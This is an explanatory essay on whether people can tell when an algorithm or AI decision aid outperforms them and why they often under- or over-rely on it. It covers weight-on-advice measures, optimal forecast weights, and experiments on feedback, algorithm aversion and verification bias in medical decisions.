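# Whether people can recognise when an algorithm is better than they are, and why they often fail to act on it

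## What is being compared, and what good use of an algorithm looks like

A decision aid is an algorithm (a rule, a statistical model or an AI system) that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. The person then has to judge how reliable their own opinion and the algorithm's are. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how well people do this. The subject goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on how well simple statistical predictions did against expert judgment. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) recounts that experts did not believe his findings. Decades passed before anyone tested that disbelief in experiments.

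Suppose a planner at a fruit wholesaler has to forecast how many crates of strawberries the firm will sell next week. She looks at the orders so far and writes down 240. Then she opens the firm's forecasting model, which shows 260. She thinks again and enters 245.

Whether that was a good decision depends first on relative performance, meaning how accurate she is, unaided, compared with the model on the same weeks. This doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked their track records. Whether she knows who is better and whether she acts on it are separate questions. She may never have compared her errors with the model's. She could also be quite sure that the model is more accurate and still send in her own number, or she could rightly follow the model every week out of habit without knowing which of them is better.

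Experiments show that people do not always act on what they know. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) had people either combine other people's estimates or revise their own after seeing someone else's. Participants mostly averaged when they combined estimates, but often ignored the advice when they revised their own, although the feedback about past accuracy was identical. People can therefore act differently on the same information about accuracy when one of the estimates is their own, though the study did not test this with algorithms, since all the estimates came from people.

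### Reliance and how to measure it

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the algorithm, whatever they say about trusting it. Our planner may dislike the model and still rely on it every week. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, cites a philosophical distinction between reliance, which may rest on observed regularities alone, and trust, which often involves expectations of goodwill and shared norms.

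For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight on advice, which some papers call the shift rate:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (algorithm − first)

The planner moved 5 crates towards the model's forecast, which was 20 crates away, so she gave it a weight of (245 − 240) / (260 − 240) = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

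The measure works poorly when the advice is very close to the person's first estimate. If the model had also shown 240, there would be no distance to cover and so no weight to compute, and if it had shown 241, a shift of one crate would count as full adoption. Some people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues set such values to 0 or 1. Averages can also mislead. A group may have a mean weight of 0.5 because everyone split the difference, or because half adopted the advice and half ignored it. A mixture of this second kind is plausible. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises four experiments by Soll and Larrick on advice from other people, in which participants chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of the cases and averaged them in only about a fifth.

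For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often the person ends up agreeing with the algorithm, or how often they override it, which means deciding against its recommendation. They use these counts because a person can't move partway from yes to no.

The formula doesn't include the true number of crates, so the weight on advice measures only how much the planner used the advice. We need a standard to judge whether she should have used it that much.

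### Three standards of good use

The simplest standard is to always follow the forecaster, human or algorithm, with the smaller average error. This is a good rule when the gap is wide and easy to see. It is almost the only rule available when the decision allows no compromise between the two forecasts, as when a doctor must either order a biopsy or send the patient home. Its weakness is that someone who picks wrongly takes on all of the worse forecaster's error.

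Averaging requires no such judgment. Suppose the wholesaler ends up selling 247 crates. The planner's first estimate was 7 too low and the model's 13 too high, so the average, 250, misses by only 3. Errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel, and when both estimates fall on the same side, the average still lands between them. Averaging therefore works best when the two are about equally accurate, or when nobody can tell which is more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze show that, for unbiased estimates with independent errors, the average beats the better of the two until one error variance is three times the other. The variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation of the errors), so one spread can be about 1.7 times the other before the average does worse than the better estimate. If the errors are correlated, the limit is lower. By the same algebra, it is about 1.5 times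 at a correlation of 0.3.

Selective reliance means following the algorithm in the cases where it is better and one's own judgment in the others. It can be the most accurate of the three approaches, but it is also the hardest to carry out. If a supermarket phones the planner about a promotion that will add 60 crates, and the model has no record of the call, she should depart well away from the model's forecast that week. In an ordinary week, when she knows nothing that the model lacks, she should stay close to its forecast if it is generally the better forecaster. If she always weighted the two forecasts equally, she would rely on the model too much in the promotion week and too little in the ordinary one.

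People seem to apply roughly that constant weight. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products and showed them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to use much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. An average weight that looks sensible can completely hide this failure, because relying too much on the algorithm in some cases offsets relying too little in others.

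Selective reliance, which means following the algorithm only in the cases where it is likely to be more accurate than the person, is the best standard when people can identify those cases. Otherwise, their choices about when to follow it are mostly noise, and they do better by giving its advice the same weight every time.

### The best fixed weight

Always following the better party and averaging both use fixed weights, 0 or 1 for following and 0.5 for averaging. The best weight need not be any of these. In 1969, Bates and Granger showed how to find it for pairs of forecasts, and the solution takes only a few lines. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the large literature that followed.

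Let h be the spread of the human's errors, a the spread of the algorithm's, and r the correlation between the two. Assume that neither party is biased, so that each is right on average. (A model that runs ten crates high every single week is easy to correct once somebody notices.) If the person puts weight w on the algorithm, the final forecast is (1 − w) times her own plus w times the algorithm's, and its error is the same mixture of the two errors. The variance of that error is

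(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a

which is the expression that Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, start from. Seen as a function of w this is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight sits at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)h² + 2w·a² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·h·a = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2r·h·a)

Even if the planner is clearly the better forecaster, with a spread of h = 8 crates against a = 18 for the model, she should still give the model some weight when their errors are uncorrelated. The best weight is then 64 / 388, or about 0.16, so in our example week she should move from 240 to about 243. At a correlation of 0.3, the numerator falls to 64 − 43.2 = 20.8 and the denominator to 301.6, so the best weight is about 0.07. The weight reaches zero when r equals h/a, here about 0.44.

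The table gives the spread of her final errors, in crates, under three policies. On her own she has 8.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight | Spread at the best weight | Spread at weight 0.25 | Spread when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |

So it can be right to give some weight to a worse algorithm, and doing so does not by itself prove a mistake. Interpreting experiments such as Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), which studied people relying on an algorithm that they outperformed, therefore requires knowing how much they relied on it and how far their errors overlapped with its errors. The column for a weight of 0.25, which the planner used, shows why. That weight is higher than it should be in both rows, but she still gains from the model when the errors are uncorrelated, whereas with a correlation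 of 0.3 she does worse than if she had ignored it. Because the error curve is symmetric around its lowest point, any weight up to twice the best one does no harm. That limit is 0.33 in the first row and 0.14 in the second.

The same argument applies when the model is more accurate. If the spreads are swapped, so that the model has 8 and the planner 18, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the model is 0.84, which leaves 0.16 for the planner. It can therefore be reasonable for a person to keep a little of her own opinion even when the algorithm is much better.

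When r is greater than h/a, the formula gives the model's forecast a negative weight, so the planner would move away from it. Claeskens and colleagues show that, in general, the best weight lies between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger. In practice, a negative weight means ignoring the worse forecast.

The top row of the table, which assumes a correlation of zero, is optimistic and unlikely to hold. In *Combining Forecasts*, a review of the empirical studies, Armstrong finds that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. Wang and colleagues give the usual reason, that forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. For example, a planner and a model that both rely on last month's orders will miss the same heatwave. A clearly worse algorithm will therefore usually deserve only a small weight.

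The planner also has to estimate h, a and r before using the formula. Professional forecasters face the same problem. Weights that they estimate from past data often do worse than a plain average, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats the poor performance of supposedly optimal weights as a problem to fix. Claeskens and colleagues explain that an estimated weight varies by chance, which adds error. When the weight varies independently of the forecasts, the added variance is the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. In the planner's case with uncorrelated errors, a weight that is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 0.16 cancels the whole gain from using the model.

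Bednarik and Schultze are more hopeful about the case of one person and one adviser, where the person has only one ratio to judge if errors are independent. They compare three policies when the person misjudges that ratio, and find that weighting by perceived accuracy beats averaging as long as the real gap is at least moderate and the misjudgment isn't severe. Averaging does better when the gap is small or hard to detect. For example, a person who is exactly as accurate as the algorithm, but thinks her error variance is a third of the algorithm's, would give it a weight of 0.25. This would remove 37.5% of her error variance, whereas averaging would remove half and ignoring the algorithm would remove none. However, their model leaves out correlated errors, and the table above shows how quickly those reduce the benefit of listening to a weaker adviser.

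Selective reliance could in principle do better than any fixed weight. If the planner's errors have a spread of 8 crates and the model's 18, and the errors are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the model is still closer to the truth in about 27% of weeks. If she could always pick the closer forecast, her spread would fall to about 6.4 crates, compared with 7.3 for the best fixed weight. Nobody can do that without knowing the answer beforehand, so 6.4 is the lowest spread that choosing between the two could achieve. How near a person can get to it depends on whether anything visible before the decision shows when the model is likely to be closer.

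### Preference for algorithms, and avoidance of them

Most of the research has instead asked whether people like algorithms or shun them. Logg and colleagues are the standard reference for liking. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that 163 was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. The mean weight on advice was 0.30 when it was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. The difference appeared again when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.21 against 0.37), and when 286 predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (0.26 against 0.38). The 119 researchers who tried to predict this last result expected the opposite.

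The numbers were identical under both labels and participants had seen no track record for either source, so these experiments isolate what people assume about each source.

The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In another experiment, 403 people chose whose answer would determine their bonus before making any estimate. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than a lay sample of 301. That comparison rests on three forecasts, one of which came with bad advice (a 12% chance for an event that happened), and the groups differed in many ways besides expertise.

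In the best-known work on the other side, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that participants turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They called this algorithm aversion, a term that now covers several different things. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected more than twenty published definitions. Some require that the algorithm be recognisably better, while others require only a general dislike. Filiz and colleagues argue that the term fits only when people know that the algorithm is superior and refuse it anyway. This strict definition would exclude people who reject a better algorithm because they never found out that it was better. A looser definition is more useful for studying them: avoiding an algorithm that would do better than the human alternative, especially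 after seeing it make mistakes.

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them both depend on the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It varied with the kind of AI and the domain, and was often an artefact of how researchers had studied it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) drew on more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. This preference depends on perceived capability, which may differ from actual capability.

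We can't tell from either label whether the reliance was correct. Irlenbusch makes the same point about calibration, which means relying on a system as much as it deserves. To judge calibration, one has to compare how people use the system with evidence of how good it is. Logg and colleagues illustrate this in a further experiment with 671 people, some of whom received an estimate from one randomly chosen participant and others an estimate from an algorithm based on the answers of 314. They gave the person's estimate a mean weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so people again preferred the algorithm. But for a typical member of the same pool, the best weight on one other person's estimate is a half, while the best weight on the average of 314 people is 314/315, or almost 1. (An error that everyone shares changes neither figure, because it is in the participant's own guess too.) So although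 participants gave the algorithm more weight, they underused it more, falling short of the best weight by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the person. Some of them may not have realised that the algorithm averaged those 314 answers, which would make this a failure of knowing more than of acting.

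## Learning who is better when every outcome is shown

Logg and colleagues showed their participants no track record, so people who underrated the algorithm had little chance to discover their mistake. With outcome feedback, people see the correct answer after each decision and can compare their own score with the algorithm's. But luck affects both scores, so it takes a surprisingly large number of decisions to tell reliably who is better.

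### How many cases the comparison takes

Suppose the planner now only has to say whether next week's sales will rise or fall. She is right 60% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so she can learn who is better only from the weeks when they disagree. She is right and the model is wrong in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of weeks, and the model is right and she is wrong in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. They therefore disagree in 46% of weeks, and the model is right in 28/46, or about 61%, of those.

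Her task is therefore like telling a coin that lands heads 61% of the time from a fair one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. By that standard, she needs about 164 disagreements, which would take about 355 weeks, or nearly seven years, to collect.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. The last two rows match an experiment described below.

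| Person right | Algorithm right | They disagree in | Better party right in | Disagreements needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 47% of cases | 55% of those | about 690 | about 1,470 |
| 60% | 70% | 46% | 61% | about 164 | about 355 |
| 52% | 70% | 49% | 68% | about 57 | about 115 |
| 95% | 70% | 32% | 89% | about 12 | about 38 |

Halving the gap in accuracy from ten percentage points to five roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell who is better. Slightly fewer cases are needed if the planner and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the planner is still right 60% of the time and the model 70%, but they disagree in only 30% of weeks. The model is then right in two thirds of the disagreements, and about 230 weeks are enough.

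People can favour themselves or the algorithm before the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. If a person is right 60% of the time and the algorithm 70%, the algorithm will usually be ahead after 40 cases. But about one person in seven will have beaten it, and another 6% will have tied. After five cases, the algorithm is ahead only half the time. Someone who beats the algorithm and concludes that she is the better forecaster will be wrong, even though she has read her evidence correctly.

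Most experiments are short by this measure. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) made 50 predictions with AI advice, and those in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) made 120 decisions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that when people got feedback, their reliance followed the assistant's accuracy after only a handful of advised questions. However, two of the three assistants were always right or always wrong.

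### When people already know the algorithm's accuracy

People who are told how accurate the algorithm is only have to find out whether they do worse. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time and a person's true accuracy is 53%, about 60 marked answers are enough to show, by the same standard, that she does worse.

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, set up this situation with psychology undergraduates in Sydney. They told participants that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, which was true for both easy and hard items. The typical participant got about 95% of easy items right but only about 52% of hard ones, barely better than guessing between two options. The best policy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy items and follow it on hard ones.

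In the first experiment, 55 people classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and another 32 judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Both groups practised on easy items with feedback after every answer. In the test they got no feedback, and the algorithm's recommendation appeared automatically on some trials. They scored about 90% on easy items, so they must have overruled most of the algorithm's mistakes there. On hard items the recommendation raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 for dots, but only to 59% and 60%, whereas they would have reached 70% by always following it.

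The second experiment used only the dots, and its 162 participants had to request each recommendation by pressing a key and waiting one second. Everyone practised on easy items, and half also practised on 80 hard ones, where they got only 53% right. Separately, half the participants saw a summary of their own accuracy after each block of test trials.

People asked for help mostly where they needed it, on the hard items. Those who had practised on hard items requested the algorithm on 40% of hard trials, compared with 30% for those who had not, and both groups requested it on only 8% of easy trials. The summaries had no overall effect. Among people who had not practised on hard items, those who saw summaries requested the algorithm less often, on 15% of all trials compared with 24% for those who did not see them. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants used the summaries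 to track their own progress more than to compare themselves with the algorithm. Average accuracy on hard items was 61%.

In the third experiment, the researchers made the comparison as plain as they could. All 65 participants practised on both kinds of item and saw the algorithm's score alongside their own after every block. Before the test, about half were also told that using the algorithm on the harder images could get them 70% of those right. After each block, this hint group also learned how much better or worse they would have done by following that advice. They requested the algorithm on 56% of hard trials and got 65% of hard items right, compared with 47% and 63% for the others. Neither difference was statistically reliable. The hint group did pass 65% in more of the six blocks (an average of 4.2 against 3.3), but Liang and colleagues treat this result with caution. Both groups requested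 the algorithm more often on hard items as the test went on.

So people chose the right cases for the algorithm but fell short mainly because they didn't ask for its advice often enough. Overruling the advice explains little of the shortfall, because participants who asked on a hard trial usually followed it. Average agreement was at least 83% in every condition. Someone who asks on half of the hard trials, always follows the advice and gets 52% of the rest right will score 61%, which is about what people scored in the second experiment.

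Overconfidence doesn't explain it well either. According to the supplement to *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants estimated after practice how many of 100 further images they would get right. After the hard items, 102 of 147 people underestimated their accuracy, although it was already close to chance.

The incentives may partly explain why participants did not use the algorithm more often. In the second experiment, a correct answer was worth about one Australian cent, so requesting advice on a hard trial earned a participant less than a fifth of a cent on average and meant waiting a second. In the third, participants who did well enough on easy items earned the full bonus if they scored above 65% on hard items in just two of the six blocks. Of the 65 participants, 50 earned it, and using the algorithm on every hard trial would have brought them no more money. But participants' choices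 did not depend only on what the advice was worth. In a pilot study, the researchers accidentally priced each recommendation above its value, and 37 of 44 people still bought at least one. Some participants in the main experiments said that they wanted to compete with the algorithm, or that using it felt like leaning on a crutch.

Early mistakes by the algorithm did little to discourage people from using it. Liang and colleagues looked at 73 participants who had requested it on easy trials near the start, where they could tell whether it was right. Even those who had seen it make only mistakes often kept requesting it for hard items. This contrasts with the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues reported, probably because participants knew to expect errors in 30% of cases. That knowledge also limits the experiments as evidence about learning, since nobody had to work out the algorithm's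 accuracy from outcomes.

### When an outcome doesn't settle who was right

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants, if released, would be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant estimated the probability for 40 cases, in steps of 10%. In each setting, one group worked alone and five groups saw a risk assessment's prediction, presented in different ways.

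At the end of the study, Green and Chen asked participants how confident they had been in their decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. No group showed a positive relationship between confidence and the quality of participants' predictions, or between ratings of the algorithm and its performance, and some of the relationships were negative.

This is weaker evidence that people can't learn than it looks. Only one of the five groups that saw the algorithm's predictions (210 people in the pretrial setting and 113 in the loans setting) found out what had happened after each case. Everyone in a given setting used the same algorithm, so its performance varied between participants only because they saw different sets of 40 cases. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and the worst possible one scores 0. If an algorithm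 gives every defendant a 30% risk, and 30% of them do violate the terms of release, its average score over 40 cases will vary between participants with a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Ratings on a five-point scale would be very unlikely to reflect differences that small. Participants were also rating the algorithm alone, so someone who gave it a middling rating may still have known that it was better than they were.

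Feedback lowered accuracy, and this effect is harder to explain away. In the pretrial setting, people who saw the algorithm's predictions scored 0.774 without feedback and 0.751 with it. People working alone scored 0.750, and the algorithm scored 0.803. Feedback also lowered accuracy in the loans setting, from 0.802 to 0.779. In the pretrial group that got feedback, 42.9% of first predictions matched the algorithm's, but once people had seen one outcome, the share averaged 26.4%. Many had switched to predictions near 0% or 100%.

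Their mistake is understandable, because each defendant either violates the terms of release or doesn't. A prediction of 30% therefore never looks exactly right, even when it is the best one available, while 0% looks perfect whenever there is no violation. Someone who learns from each outcome in isolation will drift towards extreme predictions and away from a well-calibrated algorithm. This lowered their scores a lot, since entering 50% for every defendant would have scored 0.75, and entering 30% would have scored about 0.78.

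An older experiment with simpler answers found something similar. As Liang and colleagues recount, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to judge from three grades whether students had made the honours roll, and gave them a rule that was right 70% of the time. Most participants departed from the rule and did worse than it, and those who got feedback departed from it more. People seem to respond to each miss by looking for something better, even when nothing better is available.

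Reliance in Green and Chen's experiment varied between cases, but it seldom followed the algorithm's accuracy. When the algorithm's risk estimate was higher than the average estimate of people working alone, participants who saw its prediction in plain form gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. People could also learn from the algorithm without being able to rate it accurately. One group made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, then revised theirs. Even their first predictions were better than those of people working alone (0.772 against 0.750 in the pretrial setting), apparently because they had learned from the algorithm's earlier predictions what a sensible number looked like. Yet this group tended to rate the algorithm lower when it had done better.

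Rock–Paper–Scissors avoids the ambiguity of probabilities, because every round ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had 88 people play 50 rounds against human opponents with help from an algorithm trained to spot patterns in human play. Participants chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their move or switched. After each round, they could see how their first move and the recommended one would have done. They still rejected about half of the advice that contradicted their first move, and they rejected slightly more in the second half of the game than in the first. Their average score was 50.13, where 50 is a tie.

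But the algorithm had only a small advantage. Always following it would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. A win earned two points and a draw one, so this would have added about 0.09 points a round. By the standard used for the planner, a player would need roughly 1,250 rounds to distinguish this advantage from luck, assuming that the advice differs from the player's own choice in two rounds out of three, as the rejection rates imply. Most players could not have learned from fifty rounds that the advice was worth taking.

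The more often the algorithm's advice would have won in the first few rounds, the less often people rejected it later. Neither the record of their own first choices nor their performance in an earlier game against the algorithm made a significant difference. They seem to have tracked how well the algorithm did without comparing it with how well they did themselves.

Players also judged the same result differently depending on whose choice had led to it. After following the advice, they rejected the next recommendation 21% of the time if they had won, 28% if they had drawn and 33% if they had lost. After rejecting the advice, they rejected the next recommendation 55% of the time if they had won, 56% if they had drawn and about 39% if they had lost. The rates are higher after a rejection partly because habitual rejecters account for more of the rejections. But when Gill and colleagues compared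 each player only with herself, they still found that a draw encouraged further rejection as much as a win did.

### What separates success from failure

People came much closer to ideal reliance in an experiment with everyday images. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants had help from an image classifier on 192 of the photographs, and they saw the correct answer after each response. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. On average, one was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. The display shaded each category according to the probability the classifier assigned to it.

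All three classifiers improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than they were. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that participants came close to a benchmark that counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier would have got it right alone. This may overstate how well participants chose between their own judgement and the classifier's. They gave no answer of their own before seeing the classifier's, so we can't tell when they overrode it and when they simply recognised the object. They could also combine a blurry outline with the classifier's second guess and reach an answer that neither they nor the classifier would have reached alone.

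The researchers suggest that people did well because they knew everyday objects and had a good sense of their own ability, because rating their confidence made them think carefully, and because they learned from feedback what the AI could do. They did not vary these factors to test the explanations. Comparing their experiment with the others gives some idea of which conditions matter, but the studies differ in too many ways for a firm answer.

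A large gap in overall accuracy helps people learn who is better, but good reliance doesn't require one, since participants also did well with the classifier that roughly matched them. Even a gap that people know about doesn't guarantee good reliance. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people could follow AI advice that they knew was 85% accurate. A treatment meant to make them worry about their image reduced the share of advice they followed by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7. A rough calculation in the paper implies that the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

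Familiarity with the task matters less than one might expect. Liang's students were not radiologists, and few people have practised judging drifting dots much, but after a short practice session the students used the algorithm selectively in both tasks.

Immediate feedback is not enough for people to learn who is better, as the risk predictions and the Rock–Paper–Scissors games show. It may be unnecessary when people already know the algorithm's accuracy and have practised the task, since Liang's first group chose the right cases without feedback during the test. Feedback seems to matter much more when people aren't told the algorithm's accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether people were over or under 21 with AI recommendations but never learned the answers, and on the whole they showed no sign of learning over time. Feedback also helps people keep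 track of their own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's confidence in their own decisions drifted towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that real-time feedback weakened the drift.

The explanation that fits the results best is that people learn who is better when they can see which cases are hard. A blurred photograph or a cloud of dots with no clear direction looks hard, so the person can tell before answering that she is probably guessing. She can't tell this from a defendant's age and arrest record, or when predicting an opponent's next move in Rock–Paper–Scissors. The cue can also come from the algorithm, and people can evidently learn what it means. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether it was right, and they improved over the trials in all four conditions. They learned most when the researchers had reversed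 the signal, so that high confidence went with lower accuracy.

If that is right, people may be able to rely on an algorithm well without comparing its accuracy with their own. A student who asks for help whenever the dots look too hard to judge will choose the right cases without knowing that she is right 52% of the time and the algorithm 70%. But this method may fail when she gets easy-looking cases wrong.

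To find out whether people have made the comparison, researchers have to ask them who was more accurate. Recent experiments have come close to asking this. Tse, Hanaki and Mao collected accuracy ratings, and *More Isn't Always Better* asked participants whether the AI had seemed more intelligent than they were, though a person can think an AI is clever and still believe she did better at the task. *Learning to Trust* asked whether the AI was right, but not how often the participant would have been right herself. Researchers who do ask directly should check the answers against the cases each person saw as well as against the long-run accuracies. If participants are right 60% of the time and the algorithm 70%, one participant in seven would happen to beat the algorithm over 40 cases, and she would have good reason to say she was more accurate.

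## Learning who is better when outcomes are hidden or missing

Even people who see the correct answer after every decision take a long time to learn whether they or an algorithm is more accurate, and in most jobs they get less feedback than that. A doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy may never find out whether the mole was cancerous. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done there. People often ask a chatbot a factual question because they can't check the answer themselves.

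### When only some decisions reveal the truth

If the doctor listens to a machine, its advice affects which outcomes she sees. She finds out the correct answer only for the patients she decides to biopsy, so she learns from a distorted sample. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) built a mathematical model of this situation in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, and in the journal version they call the problem verification bias.

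In the model, she sees a long series of patients. For each one she forms her own opinion and reads the machine's recommendation. The machine is either more accurate than she is or less accurate, and she doesn't know which. Her belief that it is the better kind is a probability, b. She uses b to combine the two opinions into a chance that the patient has cancer, and orders a biopsy if that chance is high enough. If she orders one, she learns the truth and revises b by Bayes' rule:

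new b = b·x / (b·x + (1 − b)·y)

Here x is the probability that a better machine would have made this recommendation for a patient in this condition, and y is the same probability for a worse machine. If she orders no biopsy, b does not change. Because the stakes are high, she concentrates on the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients have cancer, and that she orders a biopsy whenever she thinks a patient's risk is at least that average of 20%. On her own she judges 80% of patients correctly, whether or not they have cancer. A better machine would judge 90% correctly and a worse one 70%, and the machine's errors are independent of hers. With these numbers, the model has her follow the machine when b is above one half and her own judgment when b is below it. (With other numbers there is also a middle range, in which she orders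 a biopsy only if both opinions favour it, or if either does.)

She starts at b = 0.6, so she follows the machine when it recommends a biopsy. The biopsy finds cancer. A better machine would have flagged this patient with probability 0.9 and a worse one with probability 0.7, so b rises to 0.54 / 0.82, or about 0.66. If the biopsy had found nothing, the two probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.3, and b would have dropped to 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. At these rates, it takes five successes to make up for one false alarm.

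Whether she ends up with the right belief depends on which patients she biopsies, and de Véricourt and Gurkan use two benchmarks to distinguish the possibilities. In the benchmark without interaction, she always follows her own judgment and compares the machine's recommendation with the result only afterwards. Per 100 patients, she would biopsy 16 of the 20 with cancer and 16 of the 80 without. A better machine would be right about roughly 29 of those 32, including many healthy patients whom it would not have biopsied. She always learns in the end which kind of machine she has, because its recommendations don't affect whom she biopsies.

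In the benchmark without overriding, she always does what the machine recommends, which can badly mislead her about how good it is. A machine of the better kind flags 18 of the 20 patients with cancer and 8 of the 80 without, so she orders 26 biopsies. The biopsies reveal only 18 of the machine's 90 correct judgements but 8 of its 10 mistakes. As a result, her odds that it is the better kind (b divided by 1 − b) fall to about a seventieth of what they were. If she had seen all 100 outcomes, the odds would have risen more than 100,000-fold.

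This gets worse the rarer the cancer is, because a good machine is right mostly when it leaves healthy patients alone, and she never sees those successes. With these error rates, her belief that a better machine is better sinks towards zero if fewer than about 33% of patients have cancer. If more than about 65% do, she makes the opposite mistake and becomes certain that a worse machine is better, because most of its recommendations to act turn out well.

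The full model lets her switch between following the machine and following her own judgment as her belief changes. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove what happens in each case. The table applies their results to the example, again with a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk is at least average.

| The machine is | Patients with cancer | What she comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Up to 33% | She never settles |
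| Better | More than 33% | It is better |
| Worse | Up to 65% | It is worse |
| Worse | More than 65% | Either, depending on luck |

In the first row, she keeps switching. While she follows the machine, she sees mainly its false alarms and the cancers it catches, and her belief b drifts down. Once b falls below one half, she returns to her own judgment and biopsies patients whom the machine would have sent home. Most of them turn out to be healthy, so her belief climbs again. The two drifts must cancel out in the long run, so she follows the machine for about 47% of patients and her own judgment for the rest. She is right about 85% of patients, but would be right about 90% if she always followed the machine.

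The last row needs a condition that most patients have, so this example uses a surgeon at a clinic where 70 of every 100 patients need an operation. The error rates are the same, and she operates when the chance that a patient needs it is at least 70%. If she follows a worse machine, she operates on 58 patients, 49 of whom needed it. That looks like a good record, so her belief in the machine grows. She doesn't see the 21 patients who needed the operation but whom the machine missed. If early bad luck makes her doubt the machine, she returns to her own judgment, operates on some of the patients it would have missed, and soon loses faith in it. Without that bad luck, she may never stop trusting it.

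In some ways, the model makes learning harder than it would be in practice. A missed cancer often shows up later, whereas in the model it never does. The doctor also ignores evidence that she has. The formula updates her belief only when she orders a biopsy, but a better machine would recommend 26 biopsies per 100 patients and a worse one 38. If she knew this, she could count the smaller number of recommendations in the machine's favour, which would more than reverse the fall in her belief. But most people would probably miss this. The better machine was right in 18 of the 26 biopsies it recommended, or 69%, which looks like what one would expect of a machine that is right 70% of the time, but that worse machine would have been right in only 14 of its 38, or 37%. To take the number of recommendations into account, she needs to know how common the cancer is and how often each kind of machine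 raises a false alarm, which in practice she may not.

Prejudice against machines doesn't explain the doctor's trouble either. De Véricourt and Gurkan extend the model to a person who gives extra weight to her own opinion. A moderate bias changes the level of belief at which she starts following the machine, but their proofs otherwise still hold. The cancer rates that separate the rows of the table depend only on the machine's possible error rates. She doesn't see what happens in cases where she and the machine both decide not to act, or where she would have acted but follows the machine's advice not to. Random checks would reveal some of these outcomes, though a biopsy is a lot to ask of a patient for that purpose.

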